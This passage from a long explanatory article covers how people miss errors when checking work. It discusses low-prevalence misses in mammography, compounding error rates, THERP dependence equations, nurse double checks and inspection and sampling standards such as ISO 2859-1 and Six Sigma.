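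The two conditions differed in more than the number of cancers. In the test session, the radiologists were reading in a laboratory and knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have favored the real clinic, which makes the result more striking. They could not vary only the number of cancers, because a clinic in which half of the patients had cancer would immediately seem wrong, and a laboratory session with 1 percent cancers would take thousands of normal images.

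The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, but its direction fits most of the research. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible causes of misses. When targets became rare, people could tell them from everything else almost as well as before (their sensitivity hardly changed), but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose). The effect was as large in professional searchers as in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

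There is a reason for this reluctance. Suppose the rates from the mammogram study applied to 10,000 women, 30 of whom have cancer. If the radiologists read as they did in the test session, they would find about five more cancers than in ordinary work, but they would also send about 700 more healthy women for further tests. Whether the extra detections justify the extra tests is a medical question. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a checker can find every error by rejecting everything.

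Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect in experiments that told people after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search 1,420 displays of colored letters for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between rare and frequent targets.

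The two accounts may be less opposed than they look. Someone who drifts off and presses "absent" out of habit will miss targets and raise few false alarms, which looks much like a stricter criterion in the statistics. The mind-wandering result also relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and a target in one of every ten displays is far more common than cancer in screening. The explanation still matters for the remedy, because breaks and variety would help a bored checker but do little for an alert one who has learned to expect no targets.

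### Four percent and 30 percent

Radiology is well suited to research on missed errors because, as Brady notes, the images stay on file and someone else can read them again. Reviews put radiologists' error rate in daily practice at about 4 percent, which seems to contradict their report that radiologists miss about 30 percent of abnormalities.

The larger figure comes from L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist who tested readers of chest films in the mid-twentieth century. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, he found an error rate of 33 percent on films that contained an abnormality, judged against an expert consensus. *Let us talk about mistakes* instead reports 30 percent disagreement between readers of 5,000 films and 21 percent disagreement between a reader's first and second opinions. Disagreement is not the same as error, so "Garland's 30 percent" is ambiguous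 unless the writer specifies which is meant. Brady gives modern error rates of 3 to 5 percent in daily work and an average of 30 percent in retrospective studies.

Both rates can describe the same readers on the same day. In this invented example, radiologists read 1,000 films, of which 100 are abnormal.

| | Reported abnormal | Reported normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films | 70 | 30 | 100 |
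| Normal films | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

They made 40 errors on 1,000 films, an error rate of 4 percent. Thirty of those errors were missed abnormalities, and since only 100 films were abnormal, the miss rate was 30 percent. The overall error rate is low mainly because the other 900 films were normal, and normal films are easy to read correctly. A hospital manager might care about the overall rate, but the miss rate is what matters to a patient with a tumor.

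The error rate per film can make bad work look good. If only 30 of the 1,000 films were abnormal, someone who reported every film as normal without looking would miss every patient who was ill, yet their error rate would be 3 percent, lower than the radiologists' 4 percent.

With a miss rate of 30 percent and no false alarms, the overall error rate stays at 4 percent only if no more than about 13 percent of the films are abnormal. Many departments see a far higher share. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection*, Huhtanen and colleagues (2023) reexamined 1,006 radiographs of bones and joints, 41 percent of which were abnormal. The original reports had missed 67 findings and wrongly reported 32, or about 10 errors per 100 films. The miss rate was 14 percent. If it had been 30 percent, the misses alone would have produced an overall error rate of about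 12 percent.

The denominator explains how both rates can be correct, but probably not the whole gap between them. Part of the gap comes from what researchers count as a miss. Brady cites a 1993 study of women whose breast cancer was found on a mammogram. Radiologists who reread the women's earlier mammograms saw signs of cancer in 41 percent when they didn't know the outcome and in 75 percent when they did. Retrospective studies often start from patients who turned out to be ill, and hindsight makes faint abnormalities look obvious, while studies of daily practice tend to count only the errors that a colleague noticed.

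A third way of counting gives a much lower number. *Analysis of “visible in retrospect” to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* searched for phrases like the one in its title and counted 941 reports out of 135,251 examinations, or 0.7 percent, in which a radiologist noted something that an earlier report had missed. This figure is a minimum, because a miss is counted only if the patient comes back for another scan, a radiologist looks at the old one, and the radiologist writes down the miss.

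### When checking lowers the error rate

A check lowers the residual error rate only to the extent that it finds errors and they are corrected properly, but it raises confidence even when it finds nothing. Panko compares people to Little Jack Horner because they are pleased with the errors they have found and unaware of how many remain.

Suppose a piece of work has an even chance of containing one error, and a checker who never raises a false alarm finds nothing wrong. The chance that the work contains an error can then be calculated from how often the checker finds errors of that kind.

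| Kind of error | Detection rate | Chance that the error is there after a clean check |
|---|---|---|
| Omission from a spreadsheet | 0 | 50 percent |
| Defect in a program, middle of Panko's 2016 range | 30 percent | 41 percent |
| Planted error in a spreadsheet, on average | 60 percent | 29 percent |
| Misspelling that makes a nonword | 90 percent | 9 percent |

A check that finds no errors gives no evidence that nothing was omitted, and someone who feels reassured by it is worse off than before. It gives a little evidence that a program is free of ordinary defects. It justifies much of the confidence that people usually take from it only for the case in the last row.

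False alarms can cancel the benefit of checking when errors are rare. If 1 percent of 1,000 entries are wrong and the checker finds and fixes 60 percent of them, the check removes six errors. If the same checker also wrongly changes 0.6 percent of the 990 correct entries, it adds about six. The students who changed correct entries to match wrong ones added errors in this way. Checking very accurate material therefore lowers the error rate only if the checker almost never changes a correct entry.

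Finding an error also helps only if someone believes it is an error. Panko separates Eureka errors, which anyone accepts once they see them, from Cassandra errors, which are hard to prove even after somebody has pointed them out. For example, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports that humans who read mammograms after an AI system had read them missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those 45, the AI system had correctly marked the cancer and the human had dismissed the mark.

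People therefore err less when they can verify the result, provided that a correct value exists independently of the person who did the work, a machine or a quick calculation does the comparing, and people run the check on every item. Double entry meets these conditions, and so does putting the price of the ball back into the puzzle. Reading through finished work doesn't meet them, and although it removes 60 percent of errors, which is well worth doing, many remain and the reader can't tell how many.

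Planting errors in the work is one way to estimate how many real errors a checker has missed. If the checker finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones, the detection rate is about 60 percent, so the work probably contained about 20 real errors, of which about eight remain. The estimate of remaining errors is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, as they usually are when the real ones include omissions. Evans and colleagues suggest using their inserted mammograms in a similar way, to audit screening routinely. Planting errors may also improve checking. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report the rare ones that followed.

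## How errors add up over many steps, and how much repeated checks remove

An engineer can roughly estimate how many real errors a checker has missed by planting known errors in the work. To predict that number before the work starts, the engineer needs the error rate per step, the number of steps and the share of errors that each check misses. The arithmetic is simple, and the hardest part is deciding whether the errors, and the checks, are independent of one another.

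### Errors over many steps

Suppose a person gets each step wrong with probability p, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − p, the chance of getting two right is (1 − p)², and the chance of getting all N right is (1 − p)^N. In every other case there is at least one error, so

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^N

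| Error rate per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 9.6 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 40 percent | 99.4 percent |
| 33 percent | 33 percent | 98 percent | Practically 100 percent |

If each step has a 5 percent chance of error, at least one error becomes more likely than not after 14 steps. At 1 percent, this takes 69 steps. People tend to underestimate this growth. Panko reports that many people who accept an error rate of 5 percent per formula put the chance of an error anywhere in the spreadsheet at only 15 or 20 percent. At that rate, the chance is already 40 percent with ten formulas. A formula and its copies count as one step.

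For a few steps and a low error rate, N × p is close to the chance of at least one error. For 100 steps at 1 percent, it gives 100 percent instead of 63. This is because N × p is the expected number of errors, which here is one. Some people will make several, and 37 percent will make none. If the errors are related, the chance of at least one error changes, but the expected number is still N × p.

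### When errors cluster

Panko's wall experiment fits the formula fairly well. The students got 1.7 percent of cells wrong. At that rate, the formula predicts an error in about 35 percent of 25-cell spreadsheets, and 38 percent had one.

The assumption that errors occur independently and at a constant rate fits the audits by Powell and colleagues badly. They found 281 separate errors that produced wrong results in 50 workbooks, or 5.6 per workbook. If those errors had been scattered at random over workbooks of similar size, fewer than 1 workbook in 200 would have been free of them, but 7 of the 50 were. Differences in workbook size explain part of this, but the developers and the difficulty of the work varied too.

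In a hypothetical example, half the staff get 1 percent of steps wrong and the other half get 9 percent wrong, for an average of 5 percent. Over 100 steps, 63 percent of the more accurate half and nearly all of the other half make at least one error. Overall, 82 percent of the staff make at least one error, compared with 99.4 percent if everyone had a 5 percent error rate.

Errors also cluster when one causes the next. If a nurse misreads a child's weight, every dose calculated from it will be wrong. In the extreme case, where an error at any step means an error at every step, the chance of at least one error stays at p however many steps there are.

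Clustering therefore lowers the chance of failure in a procedure that fails if any step fails. But it makes repeated checks less effective, because an error gets through only if every checker misses it, which happens more often when their misses coincide.

### Adding checks

If one checker misses a share m₁ of the errors and properly corrects the rest, errors remain at a rate of p × m₁. If a colleague then checks the same work, misses a share m₂, and is independent of the first checker, then

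residual error rate = p × m₁ × m₂

Independence here means the colleague is as good at finding errors the first checker missed as at finding errors in general.

A job of 100 steps with an error rate of 5 percent per step produces five errors on average. If each checker misses 40 percent of the errors, one check leaves two and a second, independent check leaves 0.8. The table also shows the result under what human reliability analysts call high dependence, in which a checker misses 70 percent of the errors that the previous one missed.

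| Checks | Errors left, independent | Chance of at least one | Errors left, high dependence | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 99 percent | 5.0 | 99 percent |
| One | 2.0 | 87 percent | 2.0 | 87 percent |
| Two | 0.8 | 55 percent | 1.4 | 76 percent |
| Three | 0.3 | 27 percent | 1.0 | 63 percent |

Even after two independent checks, the job is more likely than not to contain an error. Three highly dependent checkers leave more errors than two independent ones and take 50% more checking time.

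### THERP's dependence equations

The figure of 70 percent comes from THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates these equations. In the table, k is the chance that someone fails at a task when it is independent of the previous task.

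| Dependence | Chance of failing after the previous task has failed | If k is 40 percent | If k is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 40 percent | 1 percent |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 43 percent | 6 percent |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 49 percent | 15 percent |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 70 percent | 50.5 percent |
| Complete | 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

In the 100-step job, these levels leave 0.8, 0.86, 0.97, 1.4 and 2.0 errors after the second check.

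Yang and Park note that all five equations have the same form, a + (1 − a) × k, where the degree of dependence a is 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 percent. One way to read this is that the first failure causes the second with probability a, and otherwise the second person has the ordinary chance k of failing. Dependence therefore raises the failure rate most when the second person is good. High dependence (a = 50 percent) not quite doubles the miss rate of a checker who would otherwise miss 40 percent, but multiplies by about fifty the miss rate of one who would otherwise miss 1 percent.

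An analyst has to judge which level applies. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) lists five links between two tasks that can make their failures dependent: the same plant function or system, the same location, the same people, closeness in time, and the same procedure. A failure can change the situation the next person faces, mislead people about what is happening, or use up staff and tools that the next task needs. In the quick version of the method, the analyst assigns each applicable link a probability of causing the second failure. The calculation is the same as THERP's, with several values of a instead of one.

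*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows that THERP's equations can contradict the laws of probability. In its example, one event has a probability of 70 percent and a later one 4 percent. The later event can therefore follow at most 4 out of every 70 occurrences of the earlier one, or 5.7 percent. THERP's equation for low dependence gives 8.8 percent, and the one for high dependence gives 52 percent. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by treating the 4 percent as the chance of failure without any influence from the earlier event, and accepting that the overall chance is higher. The problem does not arise for two equally likely events, such as misses by two equally good checkers.

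Herberger and Boring also object that THERP has no level for negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. An operator who fails to start one pump may take more care with the next. The Halden crews that missed one deadline and then met the next may be an example.

### Estimating dependence from student operators

The values of 5, 14.3 and 50 percent have no documented technical basis, according to Yang and Park. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

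Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from counts. Student operators at a simplified reactor simulator followed a procedure for raising power from 2 to 50 percent. For a pair of actions in the procedure, the researchers took the share of students who failed the later action among those who had failed the earlier one, and worked back to the degree of dependence:

a = (that share − k) ÷ (1 − k)

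The estimates for eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 students for each pair, are 20, 25, 33, 50, 53, 53, 100 and 100 percent. All are above THERP's value for moderate dependence.

These numbers are too weak to replace THERP's. For each pair of actions, only one or two students failed both. One of the estimates of 100 percent depends on the only student who failed the earlier action. Had that student got the later action right, the estimate would have been zero. Any pair in which no student failed both actions would also have lowered the average, but none is listed.

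The choice of k also pushes the estimates up. Yang and Park could not measure k, the rate at which students would fail an action without any influence from earlier ones, so they used SPAR-H's standard value for simple actions, 0.1 percent. The students failed far more often than that, and about a third of them failed step 8.4 of the procedure. For the pair in which step 8.4 came second, the estimate of dependence is 53 percent if k is 0.1 percent and 30 percent if k is one third. The right value is probably between the two, because earlier errors contributed to some of the failures at step 8.4.

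Yang and Park then tested which features of a pair were associated with higher or lower dependence. Working in different areas of the display lowered it by about 26 percentage points, and switching to a different kind of mental activity raised it by about 28, perhaps because diagnosing a fault and then acting on it are parts of the same job. The p-values they report could not come from eight pairs and seven coefficients, so the regression must have used more data than the pairs they list. They call the analysis preliminary. They used students because professional operators made hardly any errors on such a simple simulator, so the results may not apply to a real control room.

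### Two nurses, one dose

Hospitals supply much of the field evidence on repeated checks, because many of them require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an Australian study in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children. Hospital policy required an independent double check, in which each nurse checks every step separately, for nearly 70 percent of the doses. Nurses did this about 1 percent of the time. In 93 percent of the checks they shared information as they went, so the second nurse knew what the first expected her to find.

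When a double check was required, the observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses if the nurses completed it and 71 per 100 if they skipped it or left it unfinished. The rates are so high because the observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to check had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the others. Voluntary checks may work better because nurses ask for them when they have doubts, though the nurses and drugs in the two groups also differed.

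An older comparison, which counted errors far more narrowly, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. If the second nurse accounts for the whole difference, she caught 29 percent of the errors the first had left, or about one error per 1,160 doses. Westbrook puts a second check at 6 to 9 minutes, so preventing one error would have taken more than 100 hours of nursing time.

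Reviews have found little evidence that a check by two people removes more errors than a check by one. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covers 13 hospital studies, of which three were of good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double checks, one found no difference, and one reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 studied changes in harm to patients. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies outside health care, from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology laboratories. Two people did not find more errors than one in any of them. High-hazard industries still sometimes claim such checks as formal safeguards in their safety cases, and Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that people have confidence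 in the checks despite a lack of evidence.

Few of these studies tested independent checks. Westbrook and colleagues did, in a randomized trial where 82 nurses from two children's hospitals looked for planted errors, both alone and in pairs that had to check separately. Nurses found 66 percent of the errors alone and 78 percent in pairs. Two fully independent nurses who each find 66 percent would find 89 percent between them. THERP's equation for high dependence gives 77 percent, about what the pairs achieved even though they followed instructions to check independently.

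The gain from working in pairs differed greatly with experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience found 63 percent of errors alone and about 82 percent in pairs, close to the 86 percent expected if their checks were fully independent. Less experienced nurses found 73 percent alone and 67 percent in pairs, a drop that was not statistically significant. Overlapping blind spots explain only part of the shortfall. Westbrook attributes much of it to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. If each nurse looks less hard because a colleague will look too, the miss rates m₁ and m₂ both rise, even if the misses remain independent.

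Double checks probably work less well in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of these, the nurses' exchange included the incorrect step, but they did not recognize it as wrong.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped its mandatory checks for high-risk drugs and, over 40 months and 4,417 children, saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. That is reassuring, but a study of one unit could easily miss a small increase in rare, serious errors. In England, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) set out a more cautious trial in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*. Six hospital services will make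 a careful check by one nurse the default, and observers will record errors before and after the change. The aim is to find out whether a full randomized trial is practical. Double checks also make it harder to steal opioids, because a second nurse is present, so hospitals have a reason to keep them even if they don't reduce errors.

### Code inspection by one person and by a team

Software teams get more from extra checkers than hospitals seem to. Panko gives estimates that an inspector working alone finds 40 to 60 percent of the defects in a program, and a group finds 70 to 80 percent. The group therefore leaves roughly half as many defects as the lone inspector.

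Two independent inspectors who each find half of the defects would together find 75 percent, the middle of the range for groups. Panko's later estimate for a lone inspector is lower, at 20 to 40 percent. If each inspector found 30 percent, it would take four independent inspectors to find 76 percent. Panko does not give the group sizes, so these figures don't show how much the inspectors' findings overlapped.

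Code inspectors have some advantages over two nurses checking medication. An inspection usually starts with a meeting in which the author explains what the code has to do. This helps the inspectors notice omissions, though it can also pass the author's misunderstandings on to them. Inspectors also get much more time. Panko reports that testing and inspection have to take about a third of all the time spent on a program to achieve reasonable detection rates.

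### What makes a second check independent

The simplest measure is to withhold the first result from the second checker. A nurse who hears "ten milligrams" before she reads the label is likely to read ten. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Both kinds of pair did better at matching information than at analyzing it.

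Just knowing about an earlier check can make a later one less effective. Gizmodo reports a 2023 experiment in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects when told that a competent robot had already checked the boards.

A second person can help catch a mistake because she doesn't share the intentions that hide it from the person who made it. But using a different person removes only one of the five links that Kichline and colleagues list. The two people may still work from the same procedure, in the same place, a minute apart. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that junior nurses may also hesitate to question what a senior colleague has prepared. Their review lists practical obstacles too, such as interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. If a rule demands independent checks without providing the staff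 and space for them, people will mostly sign for checks that weren't independent.

Two checkers who have never communicated can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each checker misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 70 percent. Each checker then misses 40 percent overall, as in the 100-step job. Both miss 1 percent of the easy errors and 49 percent of the hard ones, or 25 percent of all errors, instead of the 16 percent expected if their misses were independent. The job ends up with 1.25 errors instead of 0.8. In THERP's terms, the degree of dependence is about 38 percent, between the moderate and high levels.

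A third reader would mostly find the easy errors again. A different method of checking works better, because it may expose errors that are hard to see by reading. A formula that looks reasonable to every reader may give a total that is clearly too small compared with last year's. A nurse who works out a dose from the child's weight may catch a wrong calculation that looks fine on the page.

Automatic tests go furthest in this direction, since they compare every item and are not affected by fatigue or by the expectation that a colleague will look. But they find only the kinds of error they cover. Suppose one person has checked the 100-step job, leaving two expected errors. An automatic test then covers the kinds of error that make up half of them and finds 97 percent of those, about what double entry achieved for the students' typing errors. This leaves 1.03 expected errors, compared with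 1.4 after a second person under high dependence and 0.8 after a fully independent second person.

Somebody also has to supply the correct answers that the test compares the work with. If a programmer misunderstands a requirement and writes both the code and its test, both will contain the same wrong answer, and the code will pass.

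## How standards decide whether a process is fit for production

Even a test that finds 97 percent of the errors it covers leaves some behind, and somebody has to decide whether the remainder is small enough to ship. The standards that engineers use for this decision differ in their details but share most of their reasoning. The tolerable residual error rate depends on how much harm one error does, how many opportunities there are to make it, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. For the person doing the work, this means

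tolerable error rate = harmful errors accepted ÷ (opportunities × chance of missing an error × chance that a missed error does harm)

A hypothetical pharmacy fills 100,000 prescriptions a year, its later checks miss one error in ten, and its managers will accept at most one harmful error a year. If one missed error in a hundred hurts a patient, the acceptable error rate at the first attempt is 1 percent of prescriptions. If every missed error hurts a patient, as might happen with some chemotherapy drugs, the acceptable rate is 0.01 percent, even if the same people are doing the same work.

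None of the standards discussed here sets a universal human error rate. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the current edition of IEC 61511, covers automatic safety systems in the process industries. It provides a framework for working out how reliable such a system has to be, but does not prescribe a level for any particular application or place direct requirements on individual operators. In the nuclear industry, IEEE 1082 is a guide to including human reliability in risk assessments. Boring (2018), in *Overview of the 2017 Revision to IEEE Standard 1082*, describes it as non-binding and says it does not favor any of the more than 60 methods now available. The guide covers how to arrive at an error probability, but not how low that probability should be.

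### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A factory that cannot inspect every item can inspect a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. The international standard for these sampling plans is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 edition. ISO says the plans also suit maintenance records and administrative procedures, so a company could use them on clerical work.

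The user first chooses an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average defect rate that the plan treats as satisfactory. *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products* (Shabushnig, 2022) reports that makers of injectable drugs choose average limits of 0.065 percent of containers for critical defects, which may endanger a patient; 0.65 percent for major defects, which may impair the product; and 2.5 percent for minor defects, which affect only its appearance. The limits get stricter as the harm increases, but the steps between them are conventional, since nobody has shown that a critical defect is ten times as bad as a major one.

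A drug maker quoted in *USP visual inspection expert answers question regarding AQL testing* samples 315 or 500 vials, depending on batch size. With an AQL of 0.65 percent, a batch passes ISO's plan for 315 vials if no more than five are defective. The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, has a plan for injectable drugs already on the market that samples 20 containers and allows no defects. The table shows how often a batch would pass each plan.

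| Containers in the batch that are defective | Passes with 315 sampled, up to 5 defective | Passes with 20 sampled, none defective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 percent | Practically always | 95 percent |
| 0.65 percent | 98 percent | 88 percent |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent |
| 3 percent | 9 percent | 54 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.1 percent | 36 percent |
| 10.9 percent | Practically never | 10 percent |

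The last column uses the formula for the probability of completing a 20-step job without errors, (1 − p)^20, where p is the share of defective containers.

The AQL mainly protects the manufacturer from having good batches rejected. An AQL of 0.65 percent does not guarantee that at most 0.65 percent of the vials are defective, though people often read it that way. In the table, a batch with 1 percent defective passes the larger plan nine times out of ten. The buyer's protection depends on the defect rate at which a batch seldom passes, which is about 3 percent for the larger plan and 10.9 percent for the smaller one.

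ISO gives the buyer further protection by having inspectors track results over a series of batches. If too many batches fail, the inspector switches to a stricter plan and may eventually stop accepting the product by sampling. Under the 1999 edition, two rejections within five batches triggered the stricter plan. If results are consistently good, the inspector can take smaller samples, and the 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping inspection of randomly chosen batches. A buyer who applies the standard to a single batch loses most of this protection, because ISO designed the standard for a continuing series from one producer and one process.

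The calculations also assume that inspectors find every defect in the sample. If they miss 30 percent, a batch with 3 percent defective looks like one with 2.1 percent, and its chance of passing the larger plan rises from 9 to 35 percent. Drug makers partly address this by inspecting every container and then sampling the ones that passed. The sample estimates the rate of defects that the first inspection missed, but the second inspectors may have trouble seeing the same defects.

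### Yield, capability and Six Sigma

First-pass yield is the share of units that come out right without rework, so it reflects how much correction a process needs, which a sample of finished goods does not show. If clerks process 100 insurance claims, get 80 right the first time, correct 18 and abandon 2, their first-pass yield is 80 percent and their final yield is 98 percent. When work passes through several independent stages, the first-pass yields multiply, so five stages at 98 percent give an overall first-pass yield of about 90 percent.

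A low first-pass yield matters even if inspectors later remove the bad units, because they miss some, so more defects before inspection mean more afterward. According to Shabushnig, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors repeatedly criticize companies over two requirements that fit this reasoning: setting a maximum reject rate and limiting how often they reinspect a batch. Companies often investigate when the reject rate is more than three standard deviations above its usual average.

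Process capability compares the natural variation in a measured result with the limits that the result has to meet. Engineers use two ratios, where σ is the standard deviation:

Cp = (upper limit − lower limit) ÷ 6σ

Cpk = distance from the average to the nearer limit ÷ 3σ

Suppose a technician fills vials with 10 milliliters, the limits are 9.7 and 10.3, and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the average is exactly 10, Cp and Cpk are both 1, and about 0.27 percent of the vials fall outside the limits. If the average drifts to 10.1, Cp stays at 1 but Cpk drops to 0.67, and about 2.3 percent of the vials fall outside the limits. Customers often require a Cpk of at least 1.33, which means the nearer limit is at least four standard deviations from the average.

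Six Sigma, which Motorola developed in the 1980s, aims for limits six standard deviations from the average on each side. A normally distributed process centered between those limits would produce about two defects per *billion*. The usual figure of 3.4 defects per million assumes that the average drifts by 1.5 standard deviations toward one limit over the long run, which leaves 4.5 between the average and that limit. The size of the drift is a rule of thumb. If it were two standard deviations, the rate would be 32 per million, about nine times as high.

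Six Sigma practitioners apply the same target to human work by counting defects per million opportunities. Panko's range of 1 to 5 percent for simple mental steps equals 10,000 to 50,000 errors per million, roughly 3,000 to 15,000 times the target. Nobody working alone comes close to the target, so a process that includes such steps can reach it only with very good checks.

The target also fits human work awkwardly. Forgetting to fill in a field is not a drift away from an average, and no standard deviation predicts how often a clerk will do it. A company can also improve its score by counting more opportunities for error. The typist with six wrong characters in her report has 1,000 defects per million keystrokes but 120,000 per million sentences.

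### Testing the inspectors

Sampling and yield both depend on inspectors, and some industries limit the inspectors' error rates. *Measurement Systems Analysis*, a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (fourth edition, 2010), sets the limits for the car industry. In a typical test, three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times, and the company already knows which parts are good.

| Measure | Acceptable | Marginal | Unacceptable |
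|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90 percent or more | 80 to 90 percent | Below 80 percent |
| Miss rate | 2 percent or less | 2 to 5 percent | Above 5 percent |
| False alarm rate | 5 percent or less | 5 to 10 percent | Above 10 percent |

The radiologists in the mammogram study would have failed the manual's limits for both misses and false alarms, in their ordinary work and in the test session. This is little evidence about their competence, because the limits suit parts that are fairly easy to classify, and a hospital that applied them would have to disqualify all its radiologists.

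Inspectors' agreement is also measured in the manual with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two inspectors each reject 10 percent of the parts and agree on 92 percent of them. If both rejected parts at random at that rate, they would still agree on 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their actual agreement is 10 percentage points higher, out of a possible 18, so kappa is 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. The manual classes values above 0.75 as good and below 0.40 as poor, so 92 percent agreement is only middling here. Inspectors can also agree because they miss the same defects, so the test needs parts whose condition is known.

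In aircraft inspection, the chance of detecting a crack depends heavily on its size, so a single detection rate is not much use. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009) aims to establish the largest crack that an inspection could miss. Inspectors examine specimens with cracks of many known sizes, and a statistician fits a curve of detection probability against size. The size at which the curve reaches 90 percent is the best estimate of the crack size that inspectors detect 90 percent of the time, but it will be too small in about half of such experiments. The handbook therefore uses a larger size, called a90/95, which would exceed the true value in 95 percent of them.

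Engineers can then assume that a crack of that size is present after every inspection and calculate how long it would take to become dangerous. The interval between inspections has to be shorter than that. A fairly high chance of missing a small crack is tolerable because another inspection can find it in time.

Much of the handbook is about preventing misleading test results. If inspectors only report whether they found a crack, the specimens should include at least 60 cracked sites, and preferably 120, plus at least three times as many uncracked ones to discourage guessing. The company should choose inspectors at random from everyone eligible, because testing only the best one makes the result invalid. It should also prevent inspectors from becoming familiar with the specimens. The handbook lists the belief that repeated inspections improve the probability of detection as a common misconception.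 All of this is guidance that contractors do not have to follow.

Makers of injectable drugs inspect the liquid for particles of glass, rubber or fiber. They usually compare inspection machines with human inspectors using a method from Knapp and Kushner's *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (1980). La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug company LEO Pharma applied this method at its plant in Vernouillet, France. Five inspectors each checked a test kit ten times, giving 50 verdicts on each unit. Ten percent of the units contained particles. Units that the inspectors rejected at least 70 percent of the time went into the "reject zone", those they rejected less than 30 percent of the time went into the "acceptance zone", and the rest went into a gray zone.

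The average detection rate for the units in the reject zone becomes the benchmark. The machine then inspects the same kit, and its average for those units must be at least as high. For a benchmark of 88 percent, statistical tables give a minimum of 12 runs through the machine with 80 units in the reject zone, and 31 runs with 30 units.

The machine therefore has to match human inspectors, whatever their error rate is. The 70 percent criterion also excludes the particles that people find hard to see. According to Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine*, an inspector's chance of seeing a particle in a vial of clear solution is close to zero at 50 microns, 40 percent at 100 microns and above 95 percent at 200. Particles of 100 microns would be in the gray zone, so a machine could miss all of them and still pass. Because the comparison uses averages, the machine can also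 miss some particles that people see easily if it does better on others.

Human inspectors have to pass a test too. In the industry guide *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025) say that a new inspector should find every critical defect in the test kit and a preset share of the major ones, while rejecting no more than perhaps 5 to 10 percent of good units. Shabushnig recommends a limit of 5 percent on false rejects and three passes in a row. The requirement to find every critical defect is strict. With ten critical defects in the kit, an inspector who finds 95 percent of such defects on average would find all ten about 60 percent of the time, and would do so three times in a row about 21 percent of the time.

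The two guides differ on fatigue. Shabushnig advises testing inspectors at the end of a shift, when they are most tired. Posset and colleagues doubt that this works, because inspectors whose jobs depend on the test are nervous, and the adrenaline counteracts their fatigue. They prefer to prevent fatigue by giving inspectors a break of at least five minutes after every 30 minutes of inspection and limiting inspection to four hours in total.

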